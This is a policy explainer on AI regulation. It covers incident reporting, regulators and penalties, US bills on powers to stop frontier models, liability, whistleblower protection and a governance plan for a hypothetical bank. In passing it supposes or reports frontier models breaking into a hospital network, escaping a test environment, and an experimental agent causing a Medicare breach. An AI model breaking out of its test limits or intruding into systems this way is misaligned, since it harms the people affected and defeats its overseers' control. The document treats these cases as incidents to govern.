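### Too many reports

Companies that fear a penalty for not reporting incidents tend to report too many. In September 2018, four months after the EU's 72-hour reporting rule for data breaches took effect, James Dipple-Johnstone, the UK's deputy information commissioner, said his office was getting about 500 calls a week on its breach line. Roughly a third of the callers decided, after talking to staff, that their breach didn't need reporting.

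The time spent on reporting also usually comes from the people who should be dealing with the incident. In *a harder target*, geomastery writes that the Australian Department of Home Affairs has conceded that compliance reporting takes scarce cyber staff away from incident response. This is a blogger's account of a government review, so it deserves some caution, but the problem is easy to believe.

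Over-reporting seems manageable for frontier AI because the few developers involved can telephone the regulator and ask whether to report an incident, as the British callers did. High-risk systems will be harder, since thousands of firms may sell them and their staff will rarely have seen a serious incident. Published examples would help those firms more than another definition. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a different remedy for personal data breaches. Companies would notify the regulator only of high-risk breaches, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72.

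Some evidence suggests that compulsory notification reduces harm. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) found that American state laws on breach notification reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6% on average. The effect is modest, and those laws work partly by warning consumers to protect themselves, which wouldn't help much when the target is a government server.

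### Fear of liability

A company's lawyers have good reason to delay an incident report and keep it vague, because a regulator may use it as evidence in a prosecution and a claimant may use it in a lawsuit.

Aviation has the best evidence on this problem. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots and others in aviation. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, which never learns the reporter's name from the system. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report mistakes without punishment. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

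Controllers must have been keeping quiet about mistakes before, since they can't plausibly have started making 65 times as many. But the comparison with AI developers is imperfect, because a controller worries about losing a job, while a large company worries about its share price, customers and competitors. Immunity from a regulator removes only some of the company's worries.

Australia's existing "limited use" rules restrict how government can use information that a hacked organisation shares with ASD or the National Cyber Security Coordinator, so that the organisation can ask for help without giving a regulator the evidence for a case against it. Recommendation 4 suggests similar protections for AI developers and others who disclose incidents.

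The same review recommends considering new criminal offences for AI companies, which could discourage them from reporting incidents. To reduce this conflict, the bill could bar authorities from using a prompt, honest report as evidence against the company that sent it, while still letting them investigate and rely on logs, interviews and other records. A late or misleading report would get no protection. Employees who report an incident their company has hidden would need separate protection, since they have much more to lose.

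### Duplicate reports

Suppose a frontier model breaks into a European hospital's network during a test, takes patient records and interrupts treatment. The developer may have to report this to the AI Office within two days. The hospital has 72 hours under data protection law to notify the privacy authority, and may also have to warn the cyber security authority within 24 hours. If a patient dies, the developer might have to report to California as well. Each report requires slightly different facts, and the staff who know them will also be busy restoring the network.

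Some rules already reduce duplicate reporting. For certain high-risk systems whose developers have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, the AI Act requires a separate report only for breaches of fundamental rights. California can designate a federal reporting rule as a substitute for its own. The code of practice lets a company combine similar incidents in one set of reports. The Commission has also proposed a single online entry point that would pass reports required by several EU cyber security and data protection laws to the right authorities.

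Australia could avoid most of the problem by accepting a copy of the developer's report to the EU's AI Office, with a short cover note on the Australian systems affected. Australia would still need to set its own deadline, because a developer that did not have to report to the EU, as was probably the case for OpenAI in August, would otherwise have no report to copy.

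## Regulators, penalties and the power to stop a model

An incident report is useful only if the authority that receives it can act on it. Most AI laws let an authority demand information and seek a fine, but few let it stop a model. The American government stopped one in June 2026 by using powers meant for controlling exports.

### Enforcement tools, from mildest to harshest

1. Information requests. The European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, and fine a company that gives false answers.
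2. Corrective orders. If a CV sorter ranks women too low, a national authority in the EU can order the software firm to fix it by a deadline. With general-purpose models, the AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue", in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.
3. Fines. These punish a breach and discourage the next one, but the money goes to the government and not to whoever suffered the harm.
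4. Withdrawal from the market. An authority can make a company stop supplying a product, or recall copies that customers already have. This is technically easy for a model that runs only on the developer's servers.
5. Orders blocking release. These are harder to justify because nobody has used the model yet, so the authority has to rely on tests and forecasts.
6. Criminal liability. Prosecutors normally have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so criminal law is poorly suited to uncertain risks. It works better against people who hide evidence or defy an order.

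The EU has the first four powers for general-purpose models, and its power to restrict a model's supply comes close to the fifth. California's frontier act relies on the attorney general to sue for a civil penalty and gives no agency the power to stop a model.

### What a breach could cost

This table applies the maximum fines to a company with worldwide revenue of $10 billion a year.

| Law | Maximum | For this company |
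|---|---|---|
| EU, prohibited practices | 7% of worldwide yearly revenue or €35 million, whichever is higher | $700 million |
| EU, most high-risk duties | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher | $300 million |
| EU, general-purpose models | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher | $300 million |
| California | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $3 million per later violation |
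| Illinois | Check the enacted text | Check the enacted text |

The company earns $1 million about every 53 minutes, so one Californian penalty would have little effect on its finances. Several violations would cost more, and a lawsuit brings bad publicity, but the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about launching a model. Fines set as a percentage of revenue deter large companies more effectively.

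Charging a fixed penalty for each day of a breach is another way to make it large enough to matter. A company fined $10 million a day would reach the EU's $300 million maximum in 30 days. Daily penalties suit a breach that the company can end whenever it chooses, such as refusing to obey an order, but they do little about a false statement it has already corrected.

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It had said that in the first year of the code of practice, the AI Office would work with companies that signed instead of penalising them for gaps in compliance. The Commission must send a company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before fining it, so four months is too short to judge the system by its fines. Early enforcement is more likely to consist of information requests and private discussions, which outsiders rarely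 see.

### One regulator or several

The EU's AI Act generally has financial supervisors check the AI that banks use for credit scoring, since they already inspect banks' lending. An employment regulator is similarly well placed to judge software that sorts CVs. But each sector regulator would need people who understand machine learning, and a small one may not be able to hire any.

A single regulator suits frontier models better. There are few developers, the necessary skills are scarce, and no existing agency is responsible for everything a general-purpose model can do. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) doubts that New York's financial services department can regulate Californian software companies as rigorously as the federal Department of Commerce could. The Illinois act gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules, so its audits depend on phrases such as "generally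 accepted auditing standards". Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause companies the least trouble, because the companies choose and pay them.

A failure by a single regulator can also affect the whole country. Bullock concedes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Letting state attorneys general enforce the same rules provides some protection if the regulator does nothing.

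The best arrangement is probably a single regulator for frontier developers, with technical staff whom sector regulators can borrow for high-risk systems. The law would also have to specify which regulator leads when a case involves both kinds of system, for example when a CV-screening tool discriminates because of a flaw in the frontier model it is built on.

### What Australia has announced and left open

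Australia plans a dedicated regulator for frontier companies but has yet to set the penalties. Its Privacy Act is one possible model. The maximum penalty for a company's serious breach is the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit it gained and, if a court can't work out the benefit, 30% of its adjusted turnover during the breach. Adjusted turnover is mainly sales connected with Australia, so for a company with A$500 million of such sales a year, the maximum penalty for a 12-month breach could be A$150 million.

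The "failure to prevent" offence that the Medicare review suggested is only an idea so far, but Australia already has a similar one for foreign bribery. Since September 2024, a company has been liable if an associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent such bribery. An AI version might make a developer liable when its model breaks into a computer system, and allow a similar defence.

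Most cases would then depend on whether the defence applied. In the Medicare case, a court would have to decide whether precautions were adequate when an experimental agent was given internet access without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The government would need to publish guidance on adequate precautions, or companies would have to guess what counts as a criminal offence.

None of the six announced duties gives the regulator a power to stop a model. The bill could add one, but the government hasn't committed to it.

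### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer. The government lifted the order on 30 June. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that this followed a Commerce Department review of national security concerns.

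Bullock doesn't take a side on whether the order was justified, but objects to how the government made it. Officials seemed to have been caught by surprise. They used powers that weren't designed for frontier models and gave the company no due process.

The order also weakens the argument that governments shouldn't have the power to stop models. The American government evidently already had it, at least for a model made by an American company. A specific law could limit that power by requiring reasons, a time limit and a way to appeal.

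### The federal bills

Several proposals in Congress would provide such a law, but none has passed.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Licensed outside organisations would have assessed whether the developers' precautions were adequate. In exchange, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

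That wording could cover much more than the three state frontier laws. Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that it would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Bullock thought that the draft was the best federal framework proposed so far, but that Congress shouldn't pass it without narrowing the override.

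Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, the subjects the bill covers. This limited scope answers much of Bullock's criticism. However, the summary doesn't include the three-year limit, so the narrower restrictions on states might last longer.

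The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only with a new finding. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the company could then challenge it in a federal court in Washington. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

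Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a licensed outside assessor. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the secretary.

The bill is weaker when an assessor finds serious problems that aren't imminent. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the company 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the assessor would give an opinion on whether that is enough. The company would have to report the opinion, but a negative one would carry no penalty of its own. The benchmark is also generous, because precautions count as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure cancer could use this to justify a lot of risk.

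Another bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in emergencies such as loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) puts the penalty for defying an order at up to $20 million a day. Companies would also have to maintain the technical ability to shut down their models, a requirement more central to this bill than to any other proposal. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the bill would make unintended conduct that kills ten people or causes $100 million in damage a reportable incident, a threshold far below the one in the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe.

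In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could also block the release of certain models, and that companies could challenge its decision in court. The negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

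Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups responded with a joint letter asking senators to have government instead of companies set safety standards, to require independent audits, and to preserve stronger state laws.

Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's own AI safety bill on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

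Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. The bill would allow emergency action against models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" and let states adopt stronger rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

| Proposal | Trigger for stopping a model | Who decides | What the government must show | Effect on state law | Status |
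|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | No stop power among its main safety provisions | Not applicable | Not applicable | Three-year override of laws on AI development | Discussion draft; its frontier provisions led to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | Written finding, justified at a hearing if challenged | Overrides state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incidents | In House committee; sponsors updated it in November |
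| Senate draft | Model judged unsafe | Federal government; details unsettled | Unsettled | Overrides state AI laws | No text published by 14 September |
| Anthropic's bill | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court | Proof of the risk before any block | Overrides some state laws | Anthropic is revising it |
| SAFE AI Act | Serious and immediate danger | Not announced | Not announced | States can go further | Outline; sponsors are still drafting the text |

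The November changes to the FRONTIER Act include a federal floor for state laws and penalties for near misses, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The Act's final effect on the states may therefore differ from that of the July version. The same article describes California recommendations from 18 November that include a power to order an immediate shutdown. The governor-elect plans to work on them with the legislature from January, without waiting for Congress.

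### Would a power to stop models work?

One objection is that officials will stop safe models. Suppose developers release 200 frontier models a year and one of them poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Even a fairly accurate test, which catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, would flag about four safe models for each dangerous one.

An 18-day suspension like the one in June would cost a company with $10 billion in annual revenue about $490 million if all its income came from the suspended model. Four wrongful suspensions would cost roughly $2 billion, not counting customers' losses. The power to suspend models would still be worthwhile if a typical catastrophe cost much more than that, which seems likely for an engineered disease but less certain for a cyberattack.

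Narrower orders would cause less disruption. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could restrict particular users, purposes or means of access. For example, an official worried about hacking could limit the model's hacking capabilities to vetted security firms while everyone else kept using it for other work.

Bureau of AI criticises triggers such as "serious and immediate danger" because they rely on judgement rather than measurement, so whoever has the power will have to interpret them under pressure. No statute can list every danger in advance, but a regulator could publish examples and testing methods. The FRONTIER Act encourages this by requiring the secretary to apply any relevant published methods before making a final finding.

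If the government has to persuade a court first, as in Anthropic's bill, a dangerous model may stay online during the case. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by making an order effective as soon as the company receives it. But a provisional order followed by a final one could last 135 days without renewal, which is a long time in this industry, and security teams that use the model to find weaknesses would lose it too. The court-first approach is better for companies, but a short emergency order followed by a quick hearing seems safer.

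Openly released models are much harder to stop, because an order to the developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. An order under the FRONTIER Act would also bind others who know about it and act together with the developer, but it probably wouldn't cover a stranger running an independent copy. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly release models this way, and expects the models' low cost and easy access to speed up adoption worldwide.

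An authority therefore needs to stop an open model before its release, when it may not know about the model. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer publish its transparency report at the same time as the model. The largest companies would have outside assessors with continuing access, but the secretary might learn of a smaller developer's model only once its weights were public, too late to stop the release. Requiring even 30 days' notice for open releases would largely close this gap.

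A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 went further. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes how systems would have to meet a Department of Energy programme's safety criteria before sale. This would let officials stop unsafe open models before release, but every developer would have to wait for approval, including those whose models pose no serious risk.

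A country acting alone has limited power over foreign developers. Australia could ban the sale of an American model to Australians, but it couldn't make an American company switch off a model in California. A sales ban wouldn't have stopped the Medicare breach, because OpenAI was running an experimental agent that it hadn't released. Australia would have needed an agreement under which American officials act on its warnings. In practice, neither government can control Chinese models with open weights, although either could stop local companies from hosting them.

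A power to stop models is still worth having, mainly for closed models whose developers regulators can reach. It would be a poor substitute for checks before release, because the most dangerous models may already be out of anyone's control by the time an emergency is obvious.

### Liability

Stopping a model doesn't compensate people it has already harmed. They generally have to sue, and may have to show who was careless, which is difficult when a developer, a software firm and an employer all contributed to the harm.

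The EU has made some of these claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must still show that a defect caused damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A court can also presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination, so a job applicant rejected by a discriminatory CV sorter would still need to use equality law.

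The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed assessors from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. The only exception is wilful misconduct causing death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". Some protection is reasonable, since few firms would assess a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them. But this version would also protect careless assessors. Bullock thinks that in Illinois, the uncertain threat of a later lawsuit is the only real reason for companies to avoid auditors who approve everything. Congress would give up that threat and rely on the licensing body to discipline bad assessors. A cap on damages would keep some of the threat without putting assessors out of business.

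Military use may leave another gap. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that legal protections for makers of traditional weapons can also shield AI companies when their models fail, even if the companies should have foreseen the risks.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees are often the first to know that a company has hidden an incident or ignored its own tests. They are also easy to punish, and in a small industry a reputation for disloyalty can end a career.

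Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report a breach of the law. Bullock criticises the June draft of the Great American AI Act for this limit, because a company could create a serious danger without breaking any rule. A separate bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would also protect people who report to government a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. This test suits frontier AI better because so few rules apply to it.

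California's frontier act protects employees who report some dangers, but only if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another role who notices that a model has escaped its test environment may have to rely on general employment law, and so may a contractor.

Australia's company law is broader in one respect, because it can protect employees, contractors and suppliers who report a danger to the public. However, a protected report made outside the company normally has to go to the corporate or financial regulator, or to another federal authority named in regulations. Unless Parliament or the government adds the new AI regulator to that list, an engineer who reports a dangerous model directly to that regulator might not be protected.

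## Building a governance structure before the rules are final

Banking, privacy and discrimination law already apply to AI, so a bank can build most of its AI governance without waiting for Australia's bill or the EU's missing standards. A hypothetical mid-sized bank with customers in Australia and Ireland has 60 AI systems, 45 bought and 15 built in-house. They include a scoring model that predicts whether a borrower will default, the CV sorter from the earlier examples, a fraud detector, a customer chatbot and a tool that summarises phone calls.

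*Beware the gap* (2024), a report by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), is the best public record of what goes wrong in firms like this. ASIC, which regulates companies and financial services, examined 624 AI uses at 23 licensed banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms, as they stood in December 2023.

The bank has nine things to do, roughly in this order.

| Step | Input | Decision | Record | Common failure |
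|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | Invoices, interviews, network logs | Which systems to register | AI register | Missing AI inside ordinary software |
| 2. Sorting | Register entry, screening questions | Risk level, and legal role in each country | Rating with reasons | Rating the risk to the bank and not to customers |
| 3. Roles | Ratings, organisation chart | Who may approve, refuse and stop | Signed list of decision rights | A committee with vague powers |
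| 4. Impact assessment | Purpose, people affected, alternatives | Approve, set conditions or refuse | Signed assessment | Exempting older systems |
| 5. Testing and monitoring | Pass marks, test data, live results | Launch, fix or withdraw | Test reports, monitoring log | Launching a supplier's update untested |
| 6. Human oversight | Alerts, complaints, staff concerns | Continue, override or stop | Overrides and stops, with reasons | Nobody on duty can stop the system |
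| 7. Records | Documents from every other step | What to keep, and for how long | Retention schedule | Nobody can reconstruct an old decision |
| 8. Supplier contracts | Supplier's documents, bank's requirements | Sign, negotiate or walk away | Contract and supporting evidence | No notice of model changes |
| 9. Incident plan | Likely failures, reporting duties | Who acts and whom to tell | Plan and results of drills | Planning only for hackers |

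### The inventory

The bank should do more than ask each department what AI it uses, because people often don't think of a feature in familiar software as AI. It should also search its invoices, ask software suppliers which of their features use AI, and check network logs for visits to public chatbots. It should include simple programs that make decisions about customers, since Australia's new disclosure duty covers them even if no one would call them AI.

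The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *AI register template* (2026) is a free starting point from the Australian Government. In this sample entry, the rows from "Legal role" down are additions the bank needs.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System name and version | Personal loan default score, version 3.2 |
| System owner | Head of retail lending |
| Status | Operational in Australia; pilot in Ireland |
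| Source | Bank's modelling team, on a supplier's platform |
| Purpose | Predict whether an applicant will repay a personal loan |
| Intended use | Approve the safest applications; send the rest to a lending officer with a score |
| Known limitations and prohibited use | Unreliable for people with under a year of credit history; not for business loans |
| Foreseeable misuse | Officers decline everyone below a certain score without reading the file |
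| Data sources and type | Income, debts, repayment history, account transactions |
| Registered date | 14 March 2026 |
| Screening result | Elevated |
| People affected | Loan applicants and co-borrowers |
| Legal role | EU: developer and deployer of a high-risk system, because the bank built it and uses it to score credit |
| Who can stop it | Duty credit manager, at any hour |
| Fallback | Lending officers assess applications by hand |
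| Supplier's duties | 30 days' notice of platform changes |
| Privacy policy | Entry needed from 10 December 2026 |
| Next review | 14 March 2027, or after any major change |

AI Act Pilot, a small website about EU compliance, recommends recording each legal role and the reason for it. This is good advice because whoever approves a change to a system, such as the bank retraining its CV sorter, needs to know that the role could change too.

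A register can look complete but have gaps. One firm in ASIC's review required every model to be entered in a central register and had built a system to manage it, but when ASIC asked for a list, the firm found that some models were missing. Internal audit could look for similar gaps by picking 20 software contracts at random and checking whether the register includes every AI feature they cover.

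Staff also use AI tools that their organisation hasn't bought. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA, 2026) found that banks, insurers and pension funds often relied on written policies or on detecting this use afterwards. A rule against pasting customer files into a public chatbot works much better if the bank's network also blocks the upload.

### Sorting by risk and legal role

The questions for spotting riskier uses in the National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) cover whether a system affects someone's legal position or something similarly important, whether that person would struggle to challenge the result, and whether the system uses sensitive data, affects children or acts without real supervision. With the Centre's shorter screening tool, a single "yes" means consulting senior leaders or a governance committee before detailed planning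 (National Artificial Intelligence Centre, 2025).

Suppose the bank rates 48 of its uses as normal and 12 as elevated. It also rejects as unacceptable a proposed marketing tool that would choose messages based on how upset a customer seems.

Legal categories are a poor substitute for this exercise. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. Yet a false fraud alarm can freeze the account someone's wages are paid into, which may be worse than being refused a loan. The bank should rate its fraud detector as elevated and treat the legal list as a minimum.

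The usual mistake is to consider the bank's losses but not the customer's. Some firms in ASIC's review used identity checks developed overseas. They had recognised the risk of missing a fraudster and sent failed checks to staff for review, but they didn't mention in their answers that the software might fail some groups of Australians more often. Others assumed that customers could contest a wrong result, but ASIC pointed out that a customer who hits an obstacle may give up without learning that AI was involved.

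Ratings also go out of date. The Centre's example is a chatbot that answers simple questions during business hours while staff monitor it. It becomes much riskier if it starts answering harder questions all night with nobody monitoring it.

### Who may approve, refuse and stop

Every AI system needs an owner, and one executive should answer for AI across the bank. The chief risk officer is probably a better choice than the head of lending or technology, whose targets may depend on launching these systems. The Financial Accountability Regime already requires Australian banks to name the executives accountable for their key functions, so a bank can add AI to its existing list of those responsibilities.

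Decision rights should fit on one page:

- A system owner can approve normal-risk uses, and can pause any system they own.
- The chief risk officer approves or refuses elevated-risk uses, and can stop any system in the bank.
- The board's risk committee sets limits on acceptable harm. It decides whether a program may approve or decline loans without a person, and whether to restart a system that the chief risk officer stopped for harming customers.

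Without a list like this, a committee tends to discuss AI without deciding anything. Seven of the 23 firms in ASIC's review had an AI committee or were setting one up. The better ones included executives from across the firm and had clear authority, while weaker ones met infrequently and had a poorly defined mandate.

APRA found that many directors were still learning enough about AI to challenge management, and that boards relied too much on suppliers' presentations and summaries. Suppliers are unlikely to present their products' worst results, so the committee should get a one-page quarterly report from the bank's own risk staff, covering overdue assessments, complaints, overrides and stops. It should also know in advance what result would make the bank switch a system off, since APRA expects firms to have clear triggers.

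### Assessing the impact before approval

For each elevated use, the bank writes down who the system could harm, how badly and how likely, then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It should do this before signing with a supplier, because after that assessors tend to look for reasons to go ahead. The EU will require a fundamental rights impact assessment for credit scoring, so it makes sense to write one document that covers both countries.

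The assessment should compare the system with the alternatives, including a simpler model or no AI. One lender in ASIC's review deployed a credit model that its staff later described in an internal report as a "black box". They couldn't explain which variables lowered an applicant's score. The lender kept using the model for several months after the report, then replaced it with a simpler one. A proper assessment might have led the lender to choose the simpler model from the start.

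New governance processes often miss systems already in use. When ASIC asked an insurer why it hadn't applied its disclosure policy to an existing claims model, the insurer replied, "It wasn't in our process then; it is now." Starting with new models is understandable, but the older ones already affect customers. If the bank assesses one elevated-risk system a fortnight, it will finish all 12 in about six months.

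### Testing and monitoring

The bank sets its pass marks before testing, and the system's owner signs the decision to launch. When the bank buys a system, it asks for the supplier's test methods and results and checks them against its own pass marks. For riskier uses, the National Artificial Intelligence Centre also recommends an independent review of the tests. Bank employees can do this review if they didn't build the system.

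Monitoring needs a trigger that goes off for real problems and rarely otherwise. Suppose the bank gets 500 loan applications a week and normally approves 70% of them. Chance alone moves the weekly rate by about two percentage points. A trigger that goes off when the rate falls below 68% would produce a false alarm about every six weeks, and staff would learn to ignore it. A trigger set at 64% would go off by chance about once in ten years.

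But serious harm to a small group can barely change the overall rate. If 50 of the 500 applicants are aged over 60 and their approval rate falls from 70% to 50%, the overall rate drops only to 68%, which is not low enough to reach the 64% trigger. The bank therefore has to monitor important groups separately, and combine several weeks of data for the smallest.

Two lenders in ASIC's review show the difference that monitoring makes. At one, an outside supplier recalibrated the credit scores, and the lender noted that "time did not allow for thorough testing". The other lender's model also produced unexpected scores, which the lender noticed during its routine weekly check. It found the cause and looked for affected customers, but there were none.

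The bank's response to a warning matters as much as noticing it. A third firm found that its model underestimated the risk of one group of customers, so it changed the settings. This raised the prices it offered them, even though other assessments suggested that some of them might qualify for lower prices. ASIC saw no evidence that the firm had considered the effect on those customers.

### Human oversight

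Most firms told ASIC that their models had a "human in the loop", but the phrase covered arrangements ranging from a person making every decision to a person occasionally testing the model. The bank's register should state which arrangement applies. For the loan score, a lending officer decides every application that the program doesn't approve, and a duty manager can switch the program off.

The duty manager's power to stop using the score is of little use if the manager is afraid to use it or has no other way to assess applications. Assessing 500 applications by hand at 40 minutes each takes about 333 hours, or a week's work for nine full-time lending officers. If the bank has only three, it must decide in advance which applicants will wait. Otherwise the duty manager will have to choose between using a faulty score and stopping lending, and will probably keep using the score.

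The National Artificial Intelligence Centre recommends keeping alternative ways to carry out critical functions and deciding beforehand what would justify shutting a system down. The bank should practise once a year by switching the score off for a morning.

### Records

Good records let someone reconstruct a decision. For each loan application, the bank needs to record the model version, the data the model used, the score, and the lending officer's decision and reasons. Internal audit can test the records by asking the lending team to explain ten declined applications from six months ago. About ten months after launch, the internal report at the lender with the "black box" found "incomplete model documentation with missing critical elements".

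The bank can't keep every record forever, because Australian privacy law requires organisations to destroy or de-identify personal information they no longer need, and the EU has similar rules. A retention schedule should list each kind of record, the longest legal period that applies and the deletion date. Documents that describe the model usually contain little personal information, so the bank can keep them much longer than applicants' files.

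### Supplier contracts

Outside suppliers developed the models in 30% of the uses ASIC examined. They developed at least half the models at 13 of the 23 firms, and all of the models at four. Yet when APRA reviewed large firms in late 2025, it saw little evidence of contract terms covering audit rights, model updates, incident notification or changes in data handling.

This bank's contracts should require a supplier to:

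- provide documents on the system's data, tests, limits and known biases, and update them when the system changes
- give 30 days' notice of a significant model change, and keep the old version available while the bank tests the new one
- report incidents within 24 hours and provide a technical contact until the bank has resolved the problem
- let the bank or an independent auditor check its claims
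- identify the other companies it depends on, such as the developer of the underlying model
- return the bank's data and help it move to another supplier when the contract ends

The periods of 30 days and 24 hours are suggestions, but the incident period has to be shorter than the bank's own legal deadlines.

Large suppliers may refuse to negotiate. One firm told ASIC that vendors hesitate to share more than "standard marketing literature" because they worry about their intellectual property. A mid-sized bank can't make a large supplier rewrite its terms, but it can decide what to use the product for. If the supplier won't give notice of changes, a general-purpose model might still be fine for drafting internal emails, but it shouldn't be used to score loans. The bank can also ask for an independent validation report, which reveals less than disclosing the model's design would, and repeat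 the most important tests itself. One of the better firms in ASIC's review did both, and applied the same rules to bought models as to its own.

Dependence on one supplier is a separate risk. APRA found that some firms relied heavily on a single provider for several AI uses, and that few had shown strong contingency plans or tested a switch to another. Firms can lose access to a model suddenly, as happened when the American export order of June 2026 led to the suspension of two Anthropic models. A bank that had built its chatbot on either model would have needed a replacement the same day.

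### The incident plan

Most banks already have a plan for cyberattacks. The plan also needs to cover AI systems that make bad decisions, which may happen without an attacker or an alarm. It should name who can declare an incident, who stops the system, who contacts the supplier, and which authorities the bank must tell and by when. It should also cover near misses, which the National Artificial Intelligence Centre considers it good practice to report.

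The bank could rehearse a case in which a supplier calls at 4 pm on a Friday to report that an update three weeks ago made the loan score too harsh on people over 60. The duty manager switches to manual assessment. If 50 people over 60 apply each week and half are declined, the bank then has to find and recheck about 75 decisions, contact the applicants and offer loans to those it wrongly refused. If the records don't show which version scored each applicant, staff will have to guess which decisions to recheck.

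Mallesons' *ASIC and APRA issue call to action on artificial intelligence* lists preparing for incidents among the steps ASIC wanted firms to take immediately after its May 2026 letter on AI-driven cyber threats. ASIC also told firms to present the letter to their boards and risk committees.

### How the controls match standards and law

The bank doesn't need a separate programme for each set of rules. The Australian guidance condenses the ten guardrails of an earlier voluntary standard into six practices: deciding who is accountable, understanding impacts, managing risks, sharing essential information, testing and monitoring, and maintaining human control. The shorter beginners' edition of the National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* suits low-risk uses, but a bank that scores credit needs the fuller edition, which has numbered controls.

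ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, has general clauses on leadership, planning and review, plus a list of controls in Annex A. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) groups risk management work into four functions. Govern covers policies and roles, Map covers context and possible harm, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers the response to risks.

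| Bank's control | Australian guidance | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 4.1, AI register | A.4.2 | Govern 1.6 | No general duty; registration of many high-risk systems, Article 49 |
| Sorting | 3.2.1, triage | Clause 8.2 | Govern 1.3, Map 1 | Articles 6 and 25 |
| Roles | 1.1 | Clause 5.3, A.3.2 | Govern 2.1 and 2.3 | Article 17 for developers; Article 26 for deployers |
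| Impact assessment | 2.1 and 3.2 | Clause 8.4, A.5 | Map 5, Manage 1.1 | Article 9 for developers; Article 27 for some deployers |
| Testing and monitoring | 5.1 to 5.3 | Clause 9, A.6.2 | Measure 2, Manage 4.1 | Articles 15 and 72 for developers; Article 26 for deployers |
| Human oversight | 6.1 and 6.2 | A.9 | Map 3.5, Manage 2.4 | Articles 14 and 26 |
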